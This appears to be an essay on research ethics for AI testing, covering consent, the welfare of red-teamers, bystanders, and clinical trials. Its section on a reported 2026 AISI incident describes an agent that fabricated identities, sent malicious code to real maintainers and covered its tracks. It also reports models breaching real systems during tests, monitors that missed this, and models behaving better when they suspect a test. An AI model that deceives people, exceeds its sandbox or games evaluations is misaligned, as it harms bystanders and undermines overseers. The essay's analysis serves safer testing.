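Koko, a nonprofit, runs a free service on which struggling people send one another messages of support. In an experiment, people writing these messages could ask GPT-3, an OpenAI model, for a draft and then edit, send or reject it, according to Gizmodo. In January 2023 Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, said on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people this way, with some 30,000 messages. InsideHook's *This Mental Health Service Used an AI Chatbot Without Telling Its Customers* reports that people rated these messages significantly higher than ones written by humans alone, and that response times improved by 50%. But Morris added that the support stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped to write it, because "simulated empathy feels weird", as quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *Mental Health Startup Criticized for AI Use*. Koko ended the experiment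 after a few days.

After an angry response, Morris said that people had misunderstood. He said Koko had explained the AI when users joined, and that each message carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to Gizmodo Australia. This appears to conflict with the original thread, in which people found out about the machine only later. Perhaps the notes were there, but many users overlooked them and so did not learn from them that a machine was involved.

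Morris also believed the experiment was exempt from the rules on informed consent and, according to *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, thought the standard user agreement made consent unnecessary. He may have been right about the law, since the Common Rule does not cover tests that a private organisation runs without federal support. But Koko could hardly have met the conditions for a waiver, because it was dealing with people in distress and could have asked each of them in one sentence whether they would accept messages written with an AI's help.

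The Therabot trial at Dartmouth shows that researchers can study AI support for mental health with people who know what they are joining. Of its 210 volunteers, 106 used the chatbot. Landes reports in *Therabot Trial Demonstrates Promising Mental Health Benefits in First AI Therapy Study* that depression symptoms fell by up to 51%. Dartmouth reports that participants trusted the chatbot about as much as they would a mental health professional, so knowing that it was a machine evidently did not put them off.

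Like any test on volunteers, the Dartmouth trial may have attracted people who already liked chatbots, and comparing them with people on a waiting list makes almost any treatment look good. Even so, the researchers learned whether people's symptoms improved. Koko tested about 20 times as many people but learned mainly whether they liked the messages.

### What can replace individual consent

Researchers sometimes cannot ask everyone for consent, and have proposed several substitutes, which Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) arrange in a decision tree in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*. They define a social challenge study as one that deliberately exposes people or communities to risks such as deception to learn from the result, by analogy with medical trials that infect healthy volunteers.

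The first question in the tree is whether individual consent is possible. If it is, the researchers should get it. If not, they should seek permission from the group or community, give public notice, or ask an ethics board for a waiver. When a study involves deception, they should also consider whether the study could identify or harm people, and whether to tell participants about the deception later or let them opt out.

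This order is sensible, but much depends on the first answer. The Zurich researchers would presumably have said that consent was impossible, when it was only incompatible with the experiment they preferred. SACHRP's stricter reading of "practicably" would make the decision tree harder to evade.

Public notice protects choice if people see it and can avoid the test without losing much. A banner on r/ChangeMyView could have announced that some replies in March would come from AI, without revealing which. Anyone who disliked this could have waited until April to post. A person who turns to Koko in distress can't wait until the experiment ends, so notice alone would give them little choice.

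An opt-out is better, because people can refuse the test and keep using the service. Offering one on Reddit would have been easy, since the accounts could have skipped anyone who had opted out. But an opt-out works only for people who hear about it before the test reaches them, and anyone who misses the message is included by default. Including people by default is acceptable when testing a mild change, but not when trying to alter their political views.

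Asking the community protects readers and trust among members, which individual consent can miss. Even if every poster had agreed to the Zurich study, thousands of other people could have read the false stories, and members might still have stopped trusting one another. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab feared this loss of trust. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were very happy to help researchers, especially those who asked first, and pointed to a list of earlier studies.

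But moderators cannot consent on behalf of a rape survivor who posts on their forum. Sen and colleagues say that consulting a community should not replace individual consent, which seems right. Researchers should treat a community's refusal as a reason to go elsewhere, but they need more than its permission to proceed.

Debriefing comes too late to let people choose whether to take part in a test. It can let them choose to have their data deleted, if the researchers offer this, and it can correct false beliefs, though not reliably. Sen and colleagues describe a survey experiment in which just asking people about conspiracy theories raised their belief in them by 3%. The effect mostly disappeared when the question also offered an alternative explanation. Limiting a deception from the start is therefore safer than relying on correcting it afterwards.

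Broad consent means agreeing in advance to a range of future studies. Under the Common Rule, it covers only the storage and reuse of identifiable information and biological samples, so it can't authorize a live experiment. Sen and colleagues use the term more loosely, to mean agreeing to "research involving social behavior on platforms" without hearing about each study. This can protect choice if the description is specific enough for people to understand what they are agreeing to, and if they can refuse or later withdraw and still use the platform.

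Terms of service do not meet that standard. Sen and colleagues call them "a foundational level of consent", but elsewhere in the article they accept that using a platform is not meaningful agreement to take part in research. The second view is much more convincing, because accepting the terms shows only that someone opened an account, as in Facebook's experiment on emotions. The Zurich researchers could not rely even on the terms, because Reddit's user agreement prohibited what they did.

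## Red-teaming: when the testers are themselves research subjects

Red-teamers know they are testing an AI system, unlike the Reddit users in the Zurich study. Whether they are also research subjects depends on what the organisers record about them.

Suppose a developer asks 30 people to get a chatbot to produce racist abuse. If the developer keeps only the prompts, the answers and which attacks worked, it has learned about the chatbot, and the 30 people are workers or expert advisers. If it also measures their distress before and after, or studies which of them are best at the task and why, it has obtained information about living people by interacting with them. They are then human subjects under the Common Rule's definition, provided the exercise is research.

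A red-teaming exercise can be both a product test and a psychology experiment. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans to spend 45 minutes trying to provoke chatbots such as ChatGPT into demeaning people like themselves. The testers made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful. The researchers also measured the testers' distress and self-esteem before and after the exercise.

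Some records are harder to classify. If a tester needs 26 messages to break a chatbot, that number reflects both the chatbot's resistance and the tester's skill. A sensible approach is to treat the testers as research subjects if the organisers will use the number to draw conclusions about them.

Whether testers count as research subjects is a poor guide to which of them are at risk. An employee who spends months getting a model to produce violent material is not a subject if nobody studies the employee, but a volunteer who reports how hard it was to get a chatbot to reveal a television plot may well be one.

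### Staff, crowdworkers and volunteers

When employees do the red-teaming, the company needs to record only their attacks and the model's answers. It may also judge their performance, but that is ordinary management. Their protections therefore come from employment: a salary, the company's duty to keep the workplace safe, and any sick leave and health insurance the job includes. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, point out that employees usually have job security but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request. Confidentiality agreements may also stop them from raising concerns publicly.

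Companies also invite outside experts to test their models. OpenAI recruited more than 50 to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies reward them with prestige, credits for using the model or job opportunities rather than money. A salaried professor can easily turn down an invitation, but one who accepts and is harmed by the work can't claim on an employer's insurance unless the university's policy covers it.

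Anthropic paid several hundred crowdworkers without special training to do some of its early red-teaming. It told them to "make the AI behave badly" and to judge how harmful the answers were. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic also gave them questionnaires about their well-being. The questionnaires made this a study of the workers as well as the chatbot. A company that pays for such a study itself doesn't need an ethics board's approval under the Common Rule. Crowdworkers also miss most of the protections of employment, because they are usually independent contractors. Gillespie and colleagues add that this work becomes harder to trace and regulate when companies pass it to vendors overseas.

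Public red-teaming events rely on volunteers. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make leading chatbots produce harmful content, and the organisers removed technical barriers so that novices and even children could take part. Organisers can run an event like this by collecting only the conversations and scores. If researchers later use identifiable records to compare how people of different ages or backgrounds attack a chatbot, the volunteers become research subjects.

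Volunteers can leave without losing income, which makes their consent more convincing than an employee's. But someone who sits down at a laptop in a conference hall gets little warning of what may appear on the screen, and probably no follow-up. Children need more protection. In federally funded research, a parent must normally give permission and the child must usually agree. Those rules don't require this of a public event that isn't research, but its organisers could easily give children tasks that involve false facts rather than abuse.

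### Trials that measure how much AI helps novices

Some trials, which researchers call human uplift studies, test whether an AI system would help an untrained person do something dangerous. The organisers randomly give some people the AI and leave others with ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare how far each group gets. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such studies and report that the results increasingly inform decisions about AI.

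When a trial tests what novices can do with an AI's help, the participants' performance is the result, so it makes no sense to treat them only as workers. The organisers record what each person managed to do, and probably also how long it took, what mistakes they made and what they already knew. A trial with federal support needs a review board's approval and, in nearly all cases, informed consent. A company paying for its own trial could say that it is only assessing a product, but that argument is weaker than it is for an A/B test because the company wants to know what novices in general could do with the AI.

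*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed standards partly on practice in medicine and psychology, where researchers routinely treat participants as subjects. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on these trials on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments until 22 February, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

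Getting consent is fairly easy in these trials because researchers can tell participants the topic, and that the AI is assigned at random, without ruining the comparison. The risks are more unusual. A practical task might injure someone. If a record leaked showing that a named participant did surprisingly well at something dangerous, that person could come under suspicion. Participants who withdraw also can't unlearn what they learned in the trial.

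This last risk falls mostly on other people, and a review board may not catch it, because its approval criteria concern risks to the subjects. A trial could be safe for all 50 participants and still give them dangerous knowledge. Someone with security expertise should therefore also review the plan. The organisers can also substitute a harmless task that needs similar skills, but success at the substitute is weaker evidence about the dangerous task.

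### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST used harmless substitutes throughout the pilot of its testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Five organisations submitted seven applications (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). NIST tested them in three ways. In model testing, it asked each application scripted questions. In red-teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used the application as they might at home.

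The first chatbot had to discuss television series without revealing the plot, a stand-in for withholding dangerous information. The second had to plan meals around a person's allergies and preferences, and the third had to plan trips without inventing landmarks. The substitutes also protected the testers, since a successful attack on the television chatbot exposed them only to spoilers.

ARIA falls under the Common Rule more clearly than most AI testing does, because NIST describes it as research and is part of the Department of Commerce, which has adopted the rule. In an interview published by AFCEA, a US association for military communications and electronics, ARIA's lead at the time said the programme was not designed for oversight or certification.

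NIST's written commitments on human subjects became broader as the programme developed. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, June 2024) committed NIST to having its Research Protections Office approve all field testing before anyone enrolled, but made no such commitment for red-teaming. This fitted the plan to record field testers' demographics, personality and experience with chatbots, but only the number and success of red-teamers' attacks.

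By December the promise covered "all tests with users", according to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024). The document counts red-teamers among the users NIST would recruit and enrol, so the promise covered them too. NIST (2025) uses "users" in the same sense in the glossary of its pilot report.

The broader promise was appropriate, because NIST used the pilot's questionnaires to ask red-teamers how much effort their attacks took, whether they had started with a strategy and how they had adapted it. Those answers are at least as much about the tester as about the chatbot. NIST did not ask how the work had made them feel. The omission hardly matters for television spoilers, but NIST did ask whether the attacks had produced generally harmful results outside the task, so it evidently thought they might. Anyone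 who reused the questionnaire for a test involving violence or abuse would learn nothing about harm to the testers.

The slides for NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* give tips on attacking the chatbots and explain how NIST will count successes. They don't mention consent, risks or where to get help, although NIST may have covered these in separate forms. In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. A company that follows the manual at its own expense would choose whether to adopt protections for testers.

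### The evidence of harm to testers

Red-teamers play the part of someone who wants disturbing material, and they help to write it. Pendse and colleagues argue that this makes the work more dangerous to mental health than passively viewing such material. Their evidence comes mainly from other occupations. For example, actors who played patients with depression for medical trainees began to notice similar symptoms in their own lives.

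The closest experiment they cite used virtual reality to repeat Stanley Milgram's obedience study. Participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual woman whenever she got an answer wrong. They showed real signs of stress although they knew she did not exist, and showed some even when she communicated only by text. Writing abuse with a chatbot could quite plausibly have a similar effect. But red-teaming is a different task, and stress during a task is not the same as lasting illness.

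Pendse and colleagues also cite interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and poor sleep. In one set of interviews, people felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. These accounts are good evidence that the work hurts some people, but not of how many. Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, felt positive about their tasks.

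Developers have said fairly little about what support they provide testers. According to Pendse and colleagues, OpenAI stresses "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent" when describing its work with outside red-teamers. Recognizing these needs is a good start, but it doesn't show how much help testers get or whether it works, and confidentiality agreements make this hard for outsiders to check. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), who included staff from OpenAI and Microsoft, wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that few researchers, if any, had studied red-teaming itself.

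Kim and colleagues report some of the few before-and-after measurements. Their 20 participants were students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans regard as inferior to people from the capital's prestigious universities. The researchers had good reason to recruit from this group, because people who have lived with a prejudice can recognise subtle forms of it that others miss. But Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own marginalisation can easily become transactional.

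Distress rose during the 45-minute task by an average of slightly more than one standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists consider a large effect. Negative emotions rose almost as much. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group's standing, but their individual self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly. One participant said of the chatbot's insults that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

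Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Yet 14 thought the session was too short, and some were proud of helping to protect people like themselves. Excluding people from this work for their own good would therefore be a mistake.

The study had no control group, so some of the distress may have come from doing a difficult task under observation, or from answering questions about stigma. Everyone was also attacking a stereotype about themselves, which most red-teamers don't do all day. But the researchers had excluded seven applicants with signs of trauma, who might have reacted worse. They offered help for a week afterwards and none of the 20 participants reported lasting distress, but that is little evidence about the effects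 of doing this work for a year. I don't think anyone can yet give a credible figure for how many red-teamers suffer lasting harm.

### Protection as a worker and protection as a subject

Kim and colleagues' study, which their university's review board approved, shows how ethics review can protect testers. The advertisement warned people about offensive content, and the researchers explained the risks again before starting. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress and could end the session. Participants could stop at any time and still receive the full payment of $38, whereas few people with ordinary jobs can stop a task because it upsets them and still be paid.

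Research protections are mostly designed for studies that end. The Common Rule doesn't require researchers to compensate anyone they injure. If a study poses more than minimal risk, the consent form must say whether compensation or treatment is available, but it can say that neither is. An employee who is hurt at work in the United States can usually claim medical costs and part of their lost wages without proving that the employer was at fault. But many states restrict claims for purely psychological injury, the kind red-teamers are most likely to suffer.

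Other protections for red-teamers are beyond the power of a review board that approves one study at a time. Pendse and colleagues suggest that employers give red-teamers varied projects, so that nobody spends every week on the same disturbing material, and time to talk to colleagues about how the work feels. They would also like a cross-company organisation, similar to an actors' union, that could bargain for recovery time and health insurance.

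When staff are also research subjects, their consent covers the research but not the work being studied. If a company surveys its red-teamers about their sleep, an employee can decline the survey but still has to produce the violent material that might be keeping them awake. The survey also creates a risk, because a manager who sees the answers might decide that someone is too fragile for promotion. Somebody outside the management line should therefore hold the answers. A light review would be enough for a simple, confidential survey. Stricter requirements could discourage companies from asking how their testers are doing, and those companies wouldn't learn whether the work was harming them.

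Contractors are in the weakest position. They often lack an employee's benefits, and no review board protects them unless someone is studying them. Most have formally agreed to the work and may legally refuse any task. But a contractor who needs rent money and suspects that the agency sends fewer jobs to people who say no cannot refuse very freely. Better pay is fair, but it doesn't fully solve this because it also makes the worst tasks harder to turn down.

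A company could make it easier for contractors to refuse work. It could describe each category of material before a contractor accepts, offer other work at the same rate to anyone who declines, and pay for the whole session if someone stops early. One of Kim and colleagues' participants asked to stop ten minutes early and lost nothing, whereas a contractor paid for each successful attack would have lost money by doing the same. The company could also keep refusals out of the records it uses to assign future work, and continue to pay for counselling after the contract ends, since nightmares may persist.

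## AI agents that reach bystanders during tests

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a software maintainer during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had not expected the exercise to involve outsiders, so the maintainer had no chance to decline, as a contractor can when offered red-teaming work.

### The July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well AI agents can hack. It gave seven models a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents could use the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the full extent of the models' abilities.

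AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, in ten of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the worst case, the agent found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and apparently mistook it for part of the challenge. The project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, had no connection to the test, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*. The agent read up on them, proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, invented people to endorse it, and emailed both maintainers under false names. When another user warned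 publicly that the change was malicious, the agent altered its earlier work to look innocent and used one of its invented people to support its denial. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent told one of the people involved, "I don't think your warning is fair."

A maintainer refused the change. A suspicious outsider ran the code in an isolated environment built for that purpose, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. Strangers were therefore unknowingly doing some of AISI's safety work, without pay. They also suffered small but real harms, because they lost some time and were lied to.

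AISI noticed the agents' activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test system. It ended all the runs within an hour, but until then nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report on 4 August, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer when The Record asked whether anyone had contacted the police and whether any of the people affected were considering legal action.

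AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and it was resuming most of the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Whether the agent knew that people were real

Mythos 5 had called the maintainers "personas" and said they were simulated. If it really believed this, testers could protect outsiders by telling agents more clearly who is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by recreating the incident without internet access. An agent on a long task works from a running summary of its work so far. The researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with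 no part in the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people and was outside the test. But when left to continue its task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in the comparison also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people.

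Clear labels and instructions help, but testers cannot rely on them to keep an agent away from strangers such as maintainers. The agents were in a simulation and may have attacked more readily because they suspected it. That objection is weaker here than usual because Mythos 5 had already behaved this way towards real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues also report that only a small number of researchers at AISI and at Anthropic could analyse the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. This precaution was sensible because a bystander's words and personal details can end up in transcripts that several organisations want to study.

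### Other tests that reached outsiders

Two developers had disclosed similar cases in the preceding weeks. OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), one model attacked a real website because the site had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. A third model broke into a company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise.

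Anthropic believed these models had no internet access and had told them so. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the tests, had left the connection open. OpenAI reported in August that its models had broken into a real website in another of Irregular's tests, again because of a shared name. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had attacked another company after a testing error gave the model internet access, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

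Most of these cases involved organisations' computers, and only AISI's agent relied mainly on deceiving individuals. But a company's computers often hold information about people. In one of the Anthropic cases, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the website's customers were bystanders too.

### The flawed patches sent to Linux

In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, deliberately did what AISI's agent later did unprompted. They wanted to show that someone could slip security flaws into open-source software by hiding them in small, helpful-looking changes. They sent a few such patches under invented names to maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. If a maintainer seemed ready to accept one, Wu and Lu planned to point out the flaw and supply a correct version, so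 that no bad code would reach users.

The two researchers did not ask their university's IRB beforehand, because they did not think of the study as research on people. After critics complained, they applied to the board, which agreed that it was not human-subjects research. The researchers argued that they were studying how Linux handles patches and had collected no personal information about the people who handle them.

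The maintainers disagreed. In April 2021, another member of the same research group submitted poor-quality patches from a separate project. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, mistook them for a continuation of the experiment and banned the university from contributing. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote. Developers then reviewed hundreds of the university's earlier patches to check that they were genuine. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

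The maintainers understandably felt like subjects. Reviewing a patch takes skill and attention, and Wu and Lu had them review patches that the two researchers knew were bad. Open-source projects also depend on assuming that contributors mean well, and the study made that assumption look foolish. The researchers explained that maintainers who knew about the study would have been watching for bad patches. That is true of each reviewer, but the researchers could have asked one or two senior people in the project for permission without telling anyone else.

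### Whether a bystander is a human subject

The Common Rule does not govern AISI, a British agency, but its definition of a human subject shows how a rule built around subjects treats bystanders. AISI's agent interacted with the maintainers. It is a weak objection that an agent is not an investigator, because a researcher who sends emails through software has still sent them.

The condition that is harder to meet is that researchers must also obtain information about the person. AISI wanted to learn about the models, and the maintainers' replies mattered only as input for the agent, so a review board would probably have said that the maintainers were not subjects. If AISI had set out to measure how often maintainers are fooled by colleagues an AI invented, they would have been subjects, even if the emails were the same. A board would then have had to consider the deception and decide whether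 to waive consent. Under this definition, the maintainers therefore have more protection when a researcher plans to deceive them than when a researcher's system does so unexpectedly.

By this reasoning, the Minnesota board's decision looks doubtful. Wu and Lu sent flawed patches to particular people to see whether they would notice the flaws. Calling this a study of a process changes little, because the process consists of a person reading an email and making a judgment.

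However, a broader definition of "subject" would not have solved AISI's problem, because a board reviews a plan, and the plan for the hacking exercise did not involve any outsiders. To spot the danger, a reviewer would have had to ask whom the agents could reach, which was anyone with an email address or a GitHub account.

### The debate about risks to third parties

Medical researchers have argued for years about risks to bystanders, because a volunteer in a vaccine trial can infect someone who never volunteered. In 2017 an expert panel advising the US National Institutes of Health opposed, for the time being, a study that would deliberately infect people with the Zika virus. One of its main reasons was the danger to volunteers' sexual partners and unborn children. Seema Shah, who led the panel, and several colleagues later argued in the journal Science that research rules needed to deal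 with such risks properly.

One reason to leave third parties out of ethics review is that almost any study might affect somebody, so a board that could weigh every possible effect on society could block research based on a guess. Another is that outsiders already have some protection under ordinary law. They can sue if a researcher's carelessness injures them, and hacking into their computers is a crime even when a researcher does it.

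But a maintainer who never learns that a government's AI agent sent the emails cannot sue anyone. Bystanders also have a stronger claim to protection than volunteers in one respect, because they had no chance to refuse the risk. A reasonable compromise is for reviewers to count direct and foreseeable harm to people the test might reach, such as a volunteer's partner, a maintainer or a pedestrian near an automated vehicle, but not remote effects on society.

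A reviewer could have foreseen the risk to bystanders without predicting the fake identities, because AISI was setting capable hacking agents a hard task and giving them a way to reach strangers. AISI says it did not anticipate that its agents would target real people, but Willison, with the benefit of hindsight, thought it "entirely unsurprising" that models with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets.

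The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, applies the three principles of the Belmont Report to research on computers and networks and adds a fourth, respect for law and public interest. Because software separates researchers from the people they affect, under the report, researchers should identify everyone with a stake in a study, including people who are not its subjects but whose computers or data it could affect. They should also prepare a response to the harms they can foresee and a general plan for severe but unlikely ones.

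The Menlo Report fits AISI's case much better than the Common Rule does. A list of stakeholders for a test on the open internet would have included the users of large public sites. GitHub has also confirmed that the agents broke its terms of service, which is relevant to the report's fourth principle. But the report is only advisory, and a team that doesn't think its study involves people may not consult it.

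### Protecting people whom nobody can ask

Testers cannot ask bystanders for consent, so the best protection is to keep the agent from reaching them. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm whether or not they behave as expected. Anthropic's cases show that intending to prevent harm is not enough. Before a test starts, someone should try to reach the outside world from inside the test environment, because the written description of the set-up may be wrong.

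Some tests need an internet connection, but few need an unlimited one. AISI gave its agents internet access partly so that they could download tools. It could have limited downloads to an approved list and blocked the agents from sending emails, opening accounts or posting anything. It also had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Testers should give that instruction anyway, as a backup to the technical limits.

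Live monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past those limits. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in these incidents was a lack of live monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. AISI's 122 runs produced more than 212,000 messages, so software has to do most of the monitoring.

The monitor also has to check the agent's actions. Anthropic checked whether its monitoring systems would have caught its own earlier incidents. The systems that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour reliably. Those that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's malicious package, because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A monitor can block every message to an address outside the test without determining what the agent believes.

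If an agent reaches someone, that person needs to know quickly. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusion, and people who do not know about a break-in cannot change their passwords or remove harmful code. AISI published its report a week after discovering the incident. By contrast, TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 during an internal test, and that the company took three months to disclose it. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reports that the agent had opened both public and non-public files.

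Testers sometimes notify people late because they don't know about the incident themselves. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and it did not find a fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AISI has begun checking about 40,000 past runs. These searches are worth doing, but the people affected should not have to wait for them. If a tester records every outside address an agent contacts, it can work out whom to notify the same day.

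The notice should tell people which messages and accounts belonged to the agent, since someone who has dealt with several invented people may otherwise not know whom to trust. The tester should also take down what the agent posted, as AISI did with GitHub, and pay for cleaning up any damage. Some harms are hard to undo, even by deleting a post, because people may have already read it. Anthropic describes an incident, apparently not part of any formal test, in which an agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. Martin thinks clearer civil liability would help with failures in testing. It would at least give testers a financial reason to prevent them.

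### Whether realistic tests need the open internet

AISI had a serious reason to give the agent internet access, because criminals who misuse a model will have it too, and a test without it may understate the danger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Without the test, the public might have learned much later that an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

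Another problem with simulations is that models increasingly recognise them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because it was too aware of being in a simulation for the results to mean much. They also think one newer Anthropic model may have attacked less partly because it suspected its alignment was being tested. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, tests with a simulated maintainer will make them look safer than they are.

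This is a good argument for realistic tests, but such tests do not have to involve strangers who have not agreed to take part. Testers could set up a genuine public software project and pay experienced maintainers to run it for a few months, after telling them that some contributors will be AI agents. The agents would then meet real people who had consented, and testers could tell those people afterwards which contributors were machines. These tests would cost more than an open connection, the paid maintainers would be more suspicious than most, and the project could not reproduce everything an agent might find on the internet. But AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, so it evidently did not think that useful testing generally required unlimited access. It now requires its teams to justify internet access each time, instead of granting it by default.

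## Field trials in clinics, streets and public services

A developer testing an AI agent can pay volunteers to stand in for strangers, but a hospital that wants to know whether an AI tool helps its patients eventually has to use it on them. Medicine has the most developed method for reaching that point gradually. *A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides this method into three stages.

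For example, developers of a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, first study the records of past patients whose outcomes they already know. The tool then runs on current patients in real time during a silent period, when clinicians cannot see its warnings and researchers compare them with what happens to the patients. Clinicians see the warnings and act on them only in the final stage, a prospective clinical evaluation.

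Research using past records can harm patients mainly by leaking private information. Under the Common Rule, it is often exempt or qualifies for a waiver of consent, as Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady explain in *Institutional Review Board Approval*. The FDA's rules require more review. In *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (the US government's new term for AI), NIH warns that those rules treat even de-identified data as a human subject. A team training a model to predict a disease may therefore need a review board's approval even before testing the model on patients.

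Silent running usually needs review too, because the tool uses the records of current hospital patients. A board can often waive the consent requirement, since nobody's treatment changes. The risk to patients' health begins when clinicians see the output. A false alarm can lead to unnecessary medication, and the lack of an alarm can reassure a doctor who was right to worry. From then on, researchers normally need consent unless the study still qualifies for a waiver.

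The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) describes a sepsis alarm that an American supplier of electronic health records built from its own patient data and released quickly to many hospitals. Independent researchers later found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while sending alerts about nearly one in five hospitalized patients. The company disputed this but later released a revised version. A silent period of a few months in each hospital would probably have exposed the problem before nurses could learn to ignore the alerts.

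Running an AI silently, with its output hidden from staff, can't show whether accurate warnings help patients. In one randomized trial that WHO cites, an algorithm predicted sepsis three hours earlier than in the comparison group, but patients died just as often and stayed in hospital just as long.

Hospitals do not always treat the final stage as research. The Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah and the company Flatiron Health evaluated a tool that helped staff find patients who might suit hospital-level care at home. According to *A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions applied to risk prediction*, the University of Utah's IRB decided that this was quality improvement and did not need its oversight. That seems reasonable for a tool that suggests patients to staff who already run the programme, but it would be harder to defend if the tool commented on diagnoses.

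### The Penda study in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Red warns of possible danger to the patient, and the clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing but can reject the advice.

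From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians without it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which group each visit came from. After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

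These results are good but have some weaknesses. The doctors judged written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. The doctors also agreed only moderately on what counted as an error. When Penda telephoned patients about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

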